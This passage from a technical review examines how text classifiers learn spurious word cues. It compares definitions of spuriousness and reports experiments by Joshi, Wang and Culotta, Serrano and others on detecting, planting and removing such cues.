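When direct speech is common, "delicious" appears in 55 percent of sentences, and 82 percent of those (45 of the 55) are positive. The figure for "pizza" is 80 percent, so a statistical test would give similar results for the two words. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment every time. "Wasn't" is also a cue, since two thirds of the sentences that contain it are negative.

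In the balanced version, half the sentences with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, and the same is true of "wasn't". Neither word alone predicts the label, but changing either one still flips the label. A dataset can therefore pass the competency test on words that are essential to the meaning.

Eisenstein concludes that neither criterion implies the other. A skewed count is necessary for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, but not sufficient, because "delicious" is skewed too. The words worth removing are those that predict the label but do not affect it, and recognising them requires knowledge of the task. In the toy language, the word counts are balanced only if α is exactly zero and both shares are exactly one half. A real language has vastly more rules, so nearly every word will be skewed to some extent, and skew alone is weak evidence that a word is a problem.

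Many researchers became interested in word cues because negation predicts contradiction in NLI, and they regard this as a flaw in the data. The causal view doesn't explain this intuition. In the toy language, "wasn't" and "delicious" have the same status because changing either one flips the label. Eisenstein notes that treating only negation as suspicious would require a further reason.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

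Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer such a reason in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They ask two causal questions about each word instead of one:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the sentence replaced this one, given that the word is present and the example has the label.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label.

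A director's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency. Changing the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, and adding his name to a hostile review does not make it favourable. Joshi and colleagues call such a cue irrelevant. The word "not", however, can be necessary without being sufficient. In one of their examples, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". A reader must know whether "not" is present to recognise the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably produce one.

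They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, as the competency view does. They suggest reserving the term in practice for words with low sufficiency. "Not" then counts as spurious in the sense that a model should not rely on it alone, although even a perfect model has to use it.

Both probabilities are averages over contexts, and individual sentences can be exceptions. The sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends entirely on the film's name. Conversely, if the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the two would still contradict each other without "not".

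To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the cue, then labelled the changed examples themselves. Negation scored 0.8, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis 0.7, and punctuation 0. The sample was only 20 examples. If that means 20 per cue, the 95 percent confidence interval for negation runs from about 0.56 to 0.94, which still separates it from punctuation.

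The definitions give different verdicts on the four words:

| Word | Competency view | Causal view | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | spurious | spurious | irrelevant |
| pizza | spurious | spurious | irrelevant |
| not | spurious | genuine | necessary but not sufficient |
| amazing | spurious | genuine | depends on the rest of the text |

Joshi and colleagues do not classify "amazing", and whether the word is necessary depends on the text. It is necessary in "The pizza was amazing", because "greasy" would fit just as well and change the sentiment. A long review full of other praise would stay positive without "amazing", so the word is not necessary there.

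### Why the two kinds call for different remedies

If a word is irrelevant, such as a person's name, the right behaviour is easy to describe and test, because swapping the word for another should leave the prediction unchanged. This test doesn't work for a necessary word, since the prediction should change. The tester has to keep the word and vary the text around it, which brings other difficulties.

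Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter, using word overlap between premise and hypothesis as an example. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. The researchers trained two models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS, a set of high-overlap pairs written to detect models that rely on overlap, and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which the premise contained more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words.

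| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, BERT seems to rely almost completely on overlap, while on MNLI the gap is only 14 points. HANS contains sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", whose constructions are rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than overlap.

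The remedies for the two kinds of cue also differ. In further experiments with RoBERTa, the necessary cue was again word overlap. For an irrelevant cue, the researchers added "!!" to the end of the hypothesis in a quarter of the MNLI examples, 90 percent of which were neutral.

One experiment balanced the labels within each of two groups of examples, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. When the groups differed in exclamation marks, the model did about equally well on both. When they differed in word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. A model can tell that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" if it knows that "whole"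 and "entire" are synonyms, but to tell that someone who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place, it has to know something about Canada. Balancing the data does not supply that knowledge, so the model also needs more examples of the rare combinations of overlap and label.

The researchers then tried to erase each cue from the model's internal representation of a text by repeatedly finding and removing the direction that best revealed the cue. Erasing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the pairs where overlap misleads, although it should have helped on those pairs. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed steady for much longer before it fell suddenly.

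Finally, Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the cue from the representation, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. After balancing by discarding examples, the score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap stayed at about 3.5. They conclude that models keep a necessary cue because prediction requires it in combination with other words, and drop an irrelevant one once it stops being useful. Two other training methods, which give more weight to examples where the cue misleads, do not fit this explanation well. They left the score for the exclamation marks at 42.9 and 48.5, so the model hardly dropped the cue.

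Necessity may not explain the whole contrast, because an artificial token in a fixed position is also much easier to isolate than a relation between two sentences. A fairer comparison would use an irrelevant cue as diffuse as overlap, such as a writer's style.

### Sorting words by estimated treatment effects

Asking a person about every skewed word is slow, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate genuine words from spurious ones. It starts from the causal question of how the label would change if another word took this one's place. Since nobody has the edited sentences and their labels, the method looks for near-equivalents in the existing data:

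1. Train a bag-of-words classifier and take the words with the largest weights.
2. For each sentence that contains such a word, use BERT to represent the five words on either side, and find the sentence without the word whose context is most similar.
3. Subtract the second sentence's label from the first's, where positive is 1 and negative is −1. The average over all pairs is the word's estimated treatment effect.
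4. Have people mark a few hundred words as genuine or spurious, and train a classifier on these words using the treatment effect, the quality of the matches and similar measurements.

For instance, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and matched "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. The difference is 2, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. The phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both came from positive sentences, so the difference is 0.

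The table shows how well the classifier separated spurious words from genuine ones. Each score is the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the classifier learned from words in the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | Score, same dataset | Score, other dataset |
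|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the problem is hard because all the words had strong weights. The annotators judged over half of the labelled words in the book reviews spurious, so a large weight is weak evidence that a classifier should rely on a word. The scores also hold up fairly well across datasets, so people may not have to label words again for each new dataset.

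However, the method depends less on treatment effects than its design suggests. In the film-review classifier, the average similarity of the matches had a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the treatment effect. Genuine words seem to stand out partly because they occur in stock phrases with close matches. Match similarity may help sort words, but it does not show that a word affects the label.

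Wang and Culotta then took the original bag-of-words model and removed the words that the classifier rated most likely to be spurious. They tested it separately on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong class, such as negative sentences containing "Spielberg", and on sentences where it points to the right one. On the misleading sentences, the model's ability to rank positive above negative improved by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews. On sentences where the words had been helpful, that ability fell by about 20 points. These sentences were more common, so overall performance on the two groups declined. Removing "Spielberg" is therefore worthwhile only if the misleading cases matter more than their number suggests, or if they will become more common.

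Their follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, looks at the genuine words instead. A classifier that relied on them properly would change its prediction when a person edited a text to reverse its label. Wang and Culotta (2020) report that an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 10 to 37 percent lower on such texts.

### When several words point the same way

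*Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of treatment effects. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" changes little, because "marvelous" still makes the sentence positive. In the Kindle reviews, a positive word had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence contained equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. A genuinely positive word can therefore look spurious if it usually appears among other praise. The same problem probably affected Ravuru and Srivastava's test of sentiment words.

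Cheng and colleagues propose estimating necessity and sufficiency instead. Suppose that in similar contexts 90 of 100 sentences with "excellent" are positive, compared with 50 of 100 without it. If the word can only make a sentence more positive, 40 of the 90 positive sentences would not be positive without it, so its probability of necessity is 40/90, or 0.44. Of the 50 negative sentences without it, 40 would become positive if someone added it, so its probability of sufficiency is 40/50, or 0.8.

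The calculation requires each word to always shift the label in the same direction, but "not" can shift it either way. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, half the sentences with a negation are positive, and so are half of those without one. From these overall rates, the calculation gives "wasn't" a necessity of zero, although removing the negation would flip the label of every sentence that contains it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem for "not", "never" and "hardly", but say it affects only a few sentences. It would matter much more in NLI, where negation is one of the main cues.

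They tested the method on Wang and Culotta's labelled words, removing as many words as the annotators had marked spurious and counting how many of the removed words were on the annotators' list. When a trained word classifier used each method's output, necessity and sufficiency did better than treatment effects on all four datasets. On film reviews, for example, 46 percent of the words removed using necessity and sufficiency were on the list, compared with 32 percent for treatment effects. But on the Kindle reviews, necessity and sufficiency reached only 41 percent, while picking labelled words at random would be right 54 percent of the time, since 119 of the 219 were spurious. Automatic sorting can therefore help decide which words a person should look at first, but the person still has to judge them.

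### A practical test

The three questions about over-representation, reliance and error can now serve as a practical test. An analyst should ask them in order, because each takes more work than the last:

1. **Is the word over-represented in a class?** Counting answers this, and it cuts a vocabulary of thousands down to a list of suspects.
2. **Does the trained model rely on the word?** This takes edited texts, as described in the previous section.
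3. **Does the reliance mislead the model in a setting where people will use it?** Someone has to name the setting and obtain labelled examples from it, including examples where the word and the correct label disagree.

A cue that passes all three is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term. The first question is a filter rather than a strict requirement, because a model can rely on a word whose skew is too small to pass a strict test, as the experiments with planted actors' names showed.

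The third question is the one researchers most often leave vague. Bell and Wang found that papers that object to a cue because it does not generalise rarely specify which new data it should generalise to. No rule works on all possible data, so without a named setting every correlation would count as spurious.

Eisenstein's toy language shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a model learns from sentences where α is 0.6 and direct speech is common. The table gives the accuracy of three rules it could learn when tested on similar data, on data from a town where people prefer sushi (α = −0.6), and on texts with perfectly balanced negation.

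| Rule | Similar data | Sushi town | Balanced negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if the dish is pizza | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Positive if the adjective is favourable | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Combine the adjective with any negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pizza rule is a shortcut for anyone who plans to use the classifier in the sushi town. The adjective rule works as well there as on the training data, and fails only where negation is unusually common. Negation might be that common in a set of sentences written to test understanding, which is the use Gardner and colleagues have in mind. A restaurant chain that sorts its customers' comments may never see such data, and could reasonably accept the adjective rule if it can tolerate the remaining 15 percent of errors.

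The evidence needed to answer the third question depends on the kind of word. For "Spielberg", the analyst can collect negative reviews of his films, replace his name with another director's, and compare the model's error rates on the two versions. If the error rate is higher with Spielberg's name, the name misleads the model. Deleting "not" would change the correct label, so for that word the analyst needs unedited entailed and neutral pairs that contain it. These pairs should use the kinds of sentence the model will process in practice, or the test may measure how well it handles unfamiliar grammar, as HANS partly does.

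It also matters how common misleading examples are where the classifier is used. Suppose a director's name makes the classifier mistake 10 percent of the hostile reviews containing it for praise. If only one review in 1,000 is hostile and names the director, the cue adds one error per 10,000 reviews. That is negligible for a site that only publishes an average score. It matters far more to a studio that uses the classifier to find out why audiences disliked the director's latest film, because every review the studio needs is a hostile one that names the director.

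## What happens when word correlations are added to or removed from training data

Researchers can also study cues by changing how often a word occurs with each label, then training a new model to see what difference the change makes. Some experiments add a new correlation between a word and a label, and others weaken existing correlations.

### Planting "honestly" in reviews

Zhou and colleagues deleted "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, then added it to none of the one-star reviews, 25 percent of the two-star, 50 percent of the three-star, 75 percent of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. They did the same with texts labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement, with the share rising from none of the neutral texts to all of the excitement texts. After fine-tuning, they tested each model on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the reverse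 pattern, in which every one-star review contained "honestly" and no five-star review did.

The table gives macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's texts that the model labels correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes.

| Model | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reversed | Emotions, same pattern | Emotions, reversed |
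|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| A2R | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| CR | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| AFR | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

A2R, CR and AFR are designed to resist shortcuts, but none of them solved the problem. A2R and CR select the parts of a text that justify the label, and AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on under-represented types of examples.

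Zhou and colleagues conclude that the large language models lost less than BERT, which is true in most of their comparisons, but the larger Llama 2 lost 0.56 on Yelp, more than any other model in the table. They do not mark this loss as statistically significant, so the model's score probably varied a lot between training runs. The losses also overstate the harm, because "honestly" raises the first score as well as lowering the second.

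Zhou and colleagues also made weaker versions of the training data by multiplying all the insertion rates by 0.8 or 0.6, and the losses mostly shrank. They used SHAP, a salience method, to estimate how much "honestly" contributed to BERT's five-star predictions on Yelp. The average contribution fell from 1.58 at the full insertion rates to 0.53 at 0.8 times those rates.

A word test would barely detect this change. If the five ratings are equally common, then at every strength 40 percent of the reviews with "honestly" have five stars, because the multiplier cancels out. The word's PMI therefore stays the same, and its z-statistic falls by only about a tenth. The reviews without the word change more. At full strength none of them has five stars, but at 0.8 about 7 percent do. The absence of a word can also be a cue, and the usual tests don't measure it.

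Another experiment used whole categories of words. Each review began with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or a city, with countries more common at higher ratings. BERT's score on Yelp fell from 0.65 to 0.32 when the pattern was reversed, even though the test reviews used none of the place names from the training reviews. BERT had evidently learned to associate ratings with countries and cities in general. No test on the training data could have flagged the names in the test reviews, because the training data didn't contain them.

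### How a word takes on the meaning of a label

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every remaining review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. RoBERTa trained on these reviews was right 95.7 percent of the time on similar data, but only 53.3 percent of the time, close to guessing, on ordinary reviews containing at least one of the two words. A model trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size scored 95.6 percent on the same ordinary reviews.

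To see what had changed inside the model, Chew and colleagues fed it single words and compared its internal representations of them. Before fine-tuning, the words most similar to "movie" included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". The words most similar to "book" changed from words like "library" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

They measured this shift by taking a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and using a model trained on unfiltered reviews to score how positive each neighbour was. The average change was 67.4 points for "movie" but only 0.03 for "film". The model had associated the label with "movie" but not with its near-synonym, whereas BERT had generalised from country names to other country names, probably because 150 countries shared the same pattern in that experiment, which made the category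 itself a useful cue.

Pre-training did not use the labels, so Chew and colleagues tried to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pre-trained one. They did not specify which words were unreliable cues.

| Training method | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on ordinary reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Train only the final classifier | 89.5% | 77.3% |
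| Penalise changes to token representations | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalise changes to parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Train only the classifier and a set of added prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The last two methods removed most of the damage even though both words were perfectly correlated with a label in the training data. A strong cue in the data therefore doesn't necessarily harm a model badly. However, these methods can't correct associations from pre-training because they use the pre-trained model as the standard.

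### Generative and discriminative classifiers

BERT is normally used as a discriminative classifier, which estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label, and picks the label with the highest result. Naive Bayes is a simple example. GPT-2 can do the same if each of its training texts begins with its label.

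Some researchers, mostly in computer vision, have argued that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for text. The researchers began with artificial data in which one number genuinely reflected the label, a second was a shortcut that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the rest were noise. They trained two networks of similar size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. It also fell almost to chance as the researchers added more noise, while the discriminative network lost little.

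They then had a language model rewrite film reviews from SST-2 in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most biased version, 90 percent of positive reviews were in slang and 90 percent of negative ones were Shakespearean. GPT-2 and BERT both had an overall accuracy of about 90 percent, but when the reviews were divided into four groups by label and style, GPT-2's accuracy on its worst group was close to zero and BERT's was about 27 percent.

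The overall accuracy that Kasa and colleagues report probably comes from data with the same 90 percent pattern as the training set. They say they assigned styles at random in the test data, but the overall figures do not fit that. With random assignment, each group would be about a quarter of the reviews, so a model that failed on one group could not score much above 75 percent.

They argue that the difference arises because a generative classifier has to account for everything in the text, including its style, while a discriminative one can ignore whatever doesn't help predict the label. If so, the result may not fully apply to single words. Style affects nearly every word in a review, so a model that adds up evidence word by word counts it many times, but it counts a planted "honestly" only once.

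The position of the label also mattered. Kasa and colleagues trained another GPT-2 with the label after the text, so that it processed the whole text before predicting the label. On a dataset of toxic comments, with models of about 120 million parameters trained from scratch, this version had a worst-group accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 37 percent for the label-first version and 42 percent for BERT. With the standard pre-trained weights, BERT did best at 45 percent, followed by the label-last version at 41 percent and the label-first version at 33 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

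### Keeping only relationships that are stable

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the fact that a spurious cue is often more reliable in some data than in others. The training data come in two or more environments, such as different websites, and the method looks for a rule that works equally well in all of them. The usual version minimises

sum over environments e of [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²]

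Here f stands for the model's scores, Rₑ(f) is the model's average error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the scores. The slope shows whether making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce its error in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If a word points to the right class 70 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other, a model that treats it as 80 percent reliable is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. Neither slope is zero, so the penalty is positive. The model can avoid the penalty by relying on features that are equally reliable in both environments.

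Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In one experiment, they inserted tokens that matched the label in 70 percent of the texts in one environment and 90 percent in the other. In the reversed test data, the tokens never matched the label. The researchers also gave 20 percent of the texts a wrong label, so that the genuine content would not predict the label much better than the tokens did.

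| Task | Ordinary training, similar data | IRM, similar data | Ordinary training, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 81% | 76% | 12% | 67% |
| Topic of a news article | 81% | 77% | 42% | 80% |
| Thriller or romance, from the plot | 81% | 79% | 15% | 73% |

Cues were also created through a common cause and through biased selection. Across all nine combinations of task and mechanism, IRM gained 7 to 58 points on the reversed data and lost 2 to 12 points on similar data.

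IRM needs environments in which the cue's strength differs, but it doesn't need a list of suspicious words. If the strength is the same everywhere, IRM has no difference to detect and gives the same result as ordinary training. Even small differences helped in these experiments, but Grunenwald and colleagues note that an earlier study found little benefit from using MNLI's genres as environments. That is unsurprising if writers in all genres tended to contradict a premise by negating it, because negation would then be a similarly reliable cue in each.

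Another experiment trained models to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using biographies. Gender matched the typical pattern in 99 percent of the biographies in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, and the test data reversed the pattern. For the five pairs of professions with the most similar meanings, such as professor and psychologist, models trained the ordinary way were right 28 percent of the time on the test data. For the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, they were right 58 percent of the time. IRM raised these figures to 72 and 85 percent. The gender cue was equally strong for every pair, so the difference between pairs probably comes from the rest of the text. Models seem to rely more on a cue when the genuine evidence is harder to use, so counting the cue can't show how much a model relies on it.

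Actors' names were harder to suppress without losing accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" as a cue for positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" as a cue for negative ones. The names matched the label every time in one environment and 85 percent of the time in the other.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
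| Name matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With a penalty one-tenth as strong, overall accuracy stayed slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the harm from contradictory names fell by only about a fifth. In all these experiments, the researchers trained only a final linear layer on a fixed DistilBERT. IRM may work less well when all the parameters can change, because a large model can satisfy the penalty on its training data without learning a rule that holds on other data.

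### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Developers can stop a bag-of-words model from relying on a word by deleting the word from its vocabulary, as Wang and Culotta did. For a neural network, they can instead keep the texts and balance how often each word appears with each label.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried this on the datasets SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and QQP. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. In all four datasets, a single word should be almost useless for predicting the label.

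A test for bias in a trained model compares two groups of test examples for each word: those where the word appears with its usual label, meaning the one it most often has in the training data, and those where it appears with another label. If the model does not share the training data's bias, its mistakes should be equally common in both groups. The test repeatedly shuffles which examples the model got right and measures how often chance gives the usual-label group at least as many right answers as it actually had.

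Suppose a word occurs in 15 test examples, 10 with its usual label and 5 with another. The model gets two wrong, both among the five. There are 105 ways to choose two examples from 15, and 10 of them put both mistakes among the five, so the p-value is 10/105, or about 0.095. This is the same calculation as Fisher's exact test, so it doesn't require shuffling.

Serrano and colleagues pooled the examples for the 50 most skewed words per label, not counting stop words, and ran one test per model. An example counts in both groups if it contains one word that fits its label and another that does not.

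To balance the data, they weighted the training examples to bring every word's weighted label shares as close to even as possible. They did this for all words that occurred at least 100 times, except a few that never occurred with one of the labels. The table gives the average distance from the expected label shares, in percentage points. The figures for word pairs come from 200 random pairs in each dataset.

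| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 | 8.4 | not measured | not measured |

The method failed on MNLI, where the words were already close to balanced. On the other three datasets, it made single words more balanced but word pairs less so. The researchers then trained models on the original and reweighted data and ran the bias test. RoBERTa's p-values in the table are medians of three training runs. The LSTMs were not pre-trained, and each was trained once.

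| Dataset | RoBERTa, original data | RoBERTa, reweighted | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.024 | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Very strong evidence of bias remained on SNLI and QQP after reweighting. The bias can't come only from pre-training, because the LSTMs showed it too and were not pre-trained. Serrano and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to remove such bias by reweighting existing data.

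The p-values understate the effect of reweighting, at least for RoBERTa. The corresponding z-statistics fell from about 10.0 to 7.6 on SNLI and from 9.2 to 4.9 on QQP. Since the test examples were the same and overall accuracy hardly changed, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual labels probably shrank by about a quarter on SNLI and by nearly half on QQP. The skew of single words had fallen by only 30 percent on SNLI, so most of it remained. The LSTM results are harder to explain this way, because the evidence of bias on QQP grew stronger even though the skew of single words had fallen by 70 percent.

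The word "nobody" in SNLI is an extreme case that shows why reweighting examples has limited power. In the training data, 2,368 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. For each of the three labels to have a third of the weight, the 13 exceptions together need twice the weight of all the contradictions, so each would count about 364 times as much as an average contradiction. The model still trains on only 13 exceptions, which it could memorise, and any other phrase in them becomes a strong cue for their labels. This is probably part of the reason word pairs became more skewed.

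Serrano and colleagues also point out that examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality. "Favorite" is a cue for the neutral label in SNLI because a photo caption rarely reveals anyone's preferences, so an example with that word labeled entailment or contradiction may have an odd sentence or a doubtful label. Such examples would be harder even for an unbiased model, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

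### Edits that change the label half the time

Another approach adds texts instead of weights. An editor takes an existing example, makes a small change and labels the result. For a task with two labels, Gardner and colleagues worked out when the edited examples will be free of word cues.

Suppose 80 percent of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. An editor changes other words but keeps "amazing", and the label flips with probability s, whatever it was before. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

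0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6s

If no edit flips the label, the share stays at 80 percent. If every edit flips it, the share becomes 20 percent, which is just as skewed in the other direction. The share is 50 percent only if s, the fraction of edits that flip the label, is one half.

The general result also covers edits that add or remove the word itself. The edited data are balanced in only three cases: the original data had no bias, the edits flip the label half the time, or they reverse the presence of every word. The third case makes no sense in practice because it would mean adding every missing word to each text, so flipping half the labels is the only practical option.

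The proof assumes that the words in a text, the chance of editing each one and the chance of changing the label are independent. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editor can meet this condition. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" is far more likely to change a review's sentiment than replacing "film" with "movie". They therefore treat the result as a guideline and advise dataset makers to keep checking word statistics as edits come in.

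They compared this with two sets of human edits. In BoolQ, many words in the original yes/no questions were cues for "yes". For a typical word, the edits changed the answer 43 percent of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly skewed. In the IMDB film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

The rule applies to the edited texts on their own. Developers often train on originals and edits together, and in that case always flipping the label can work well. In the example above, 80 of the 100 original reviews with "amazing" are positive, as are 20 of the 100 edited versions, so the combined set is balanced. This works for words that the editor keeps. Words that the editor swaps to change the sentiment will still be skewed, but a sentiment classifier should use most of them.

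### Filtering out examples with cues

Filtering removes examples instead of editing them. An earlier study had selected SNLI examples for which a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuated during training. Gardner and colleagues found that this subset had far fewer skewed words than a random sample of the same size, including words with only a slight skew. But a filter discards a whole example because of one feature, and in an extreme case such as "nobody", it could remove nearly every example of the word.

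Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, dealt with the loss of data by generating more. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new SNLI and MNLI examples and kept those whose labels a RoBERTa model predicted with high confidence. They then built a new dataset in batches, and before each batch they calculated z-statistics for words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. They rejected any new example with one of the strongest cues for its label.

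At first, this filter would have rejected about 85 percent of the examples generated for SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's cues and reproduced them. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid them. The table shows the results for BERT with two versions of the new data. "Hard" examples are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the HANS scores come from models trained on MNLI.

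| Training data | SNLI | SNLI, hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Original plus filtered new examples | 90.7% | 81.8% | 62.6% |
| Filtered original plus filtered new examples | 88.1% | 82.8% | 67.7% |

Filtering the original data as well gave the best results on the difficult tests but lowered ordinary accuracy. The gain on HANS was 13.3 points, although scores varied by several points between training runs.

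The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing cues. The new datasets were also nearly twice as large, and the labels were checked by a RoBERTa model much stronger than BERT, which may also have improved BERT's results. A fair control would be an equally large set of generated examples that had passed the label check but not the filter. Stronger models gained less. The large version of RoBERTa rose from 75.7 to 78.7 percent on HANS when the new examples were added to the original training data.

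### Training against confirmed cues

Ravuru and Srivastava left the texts unchanged and used the patterns that UNMASK had confirmed on MNLI to change how the models trained. Their best method on HANS was a product of experts. A small model predicts the label using only the presence or absence of each pattern. During training, the method combines this prediction with the main model's, so the main model gains little from relying on the same patterns. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone. Their version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

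This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy rose from 74.5 to 78.6 percent. As on Wu and colleagues' data, the stronger model gained less, and RoBERTa without the special training still did better than BERT with it. Erasing the patterns from BERT's internal representation worked badly, lowering its MNLI accuracy by about 15 points.

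### Clean word counts and clean models

A dataset can pass a test on single words while its word pairs remain skewed, and the weights Serrano and colleagues used to correct the skew in single words made the skew in pairs worse. Testing pairs as well would help, but BERT's use of unfamiliar country names shows that a model can also learn a cue that no list of words or pairs contains. Passing a word test is therefore only weak evidence that a model trained on the dataset hasn't learned shortcuts.

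Wu and colleagues filtered their training data to avoid the strongest cues among single words, word pairs and measures of overlap. BERT trained on the most heavily filtered version still got about a third of HANS wrong, compared with half for random guessing. Unfamiliar grammar may explain some of those errors, but filtering the training data was not enough to show that BERT had stopped relying on overlap.

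After cleaning a dataset and retraining, developers should repeat the checks on the new model. The bias test that Serrano and colleagues used is convenient because it works on ordinary labelled examples. Its word list should come from the original data, since the suspect words may no longer stand out in the cleaned data. If developers also run swap tests on names and other irrelevant words, they should include some words that never occurred in the training data.

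## Word cues in toxicity filters, prompt-safety classifiers and reward models

A website may hide every comment that a toxicity filter scores above a threshold. If the filter relies on a word that harmless comments also contain, it can make a whole subject hard to discuss. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a filter trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The filter gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

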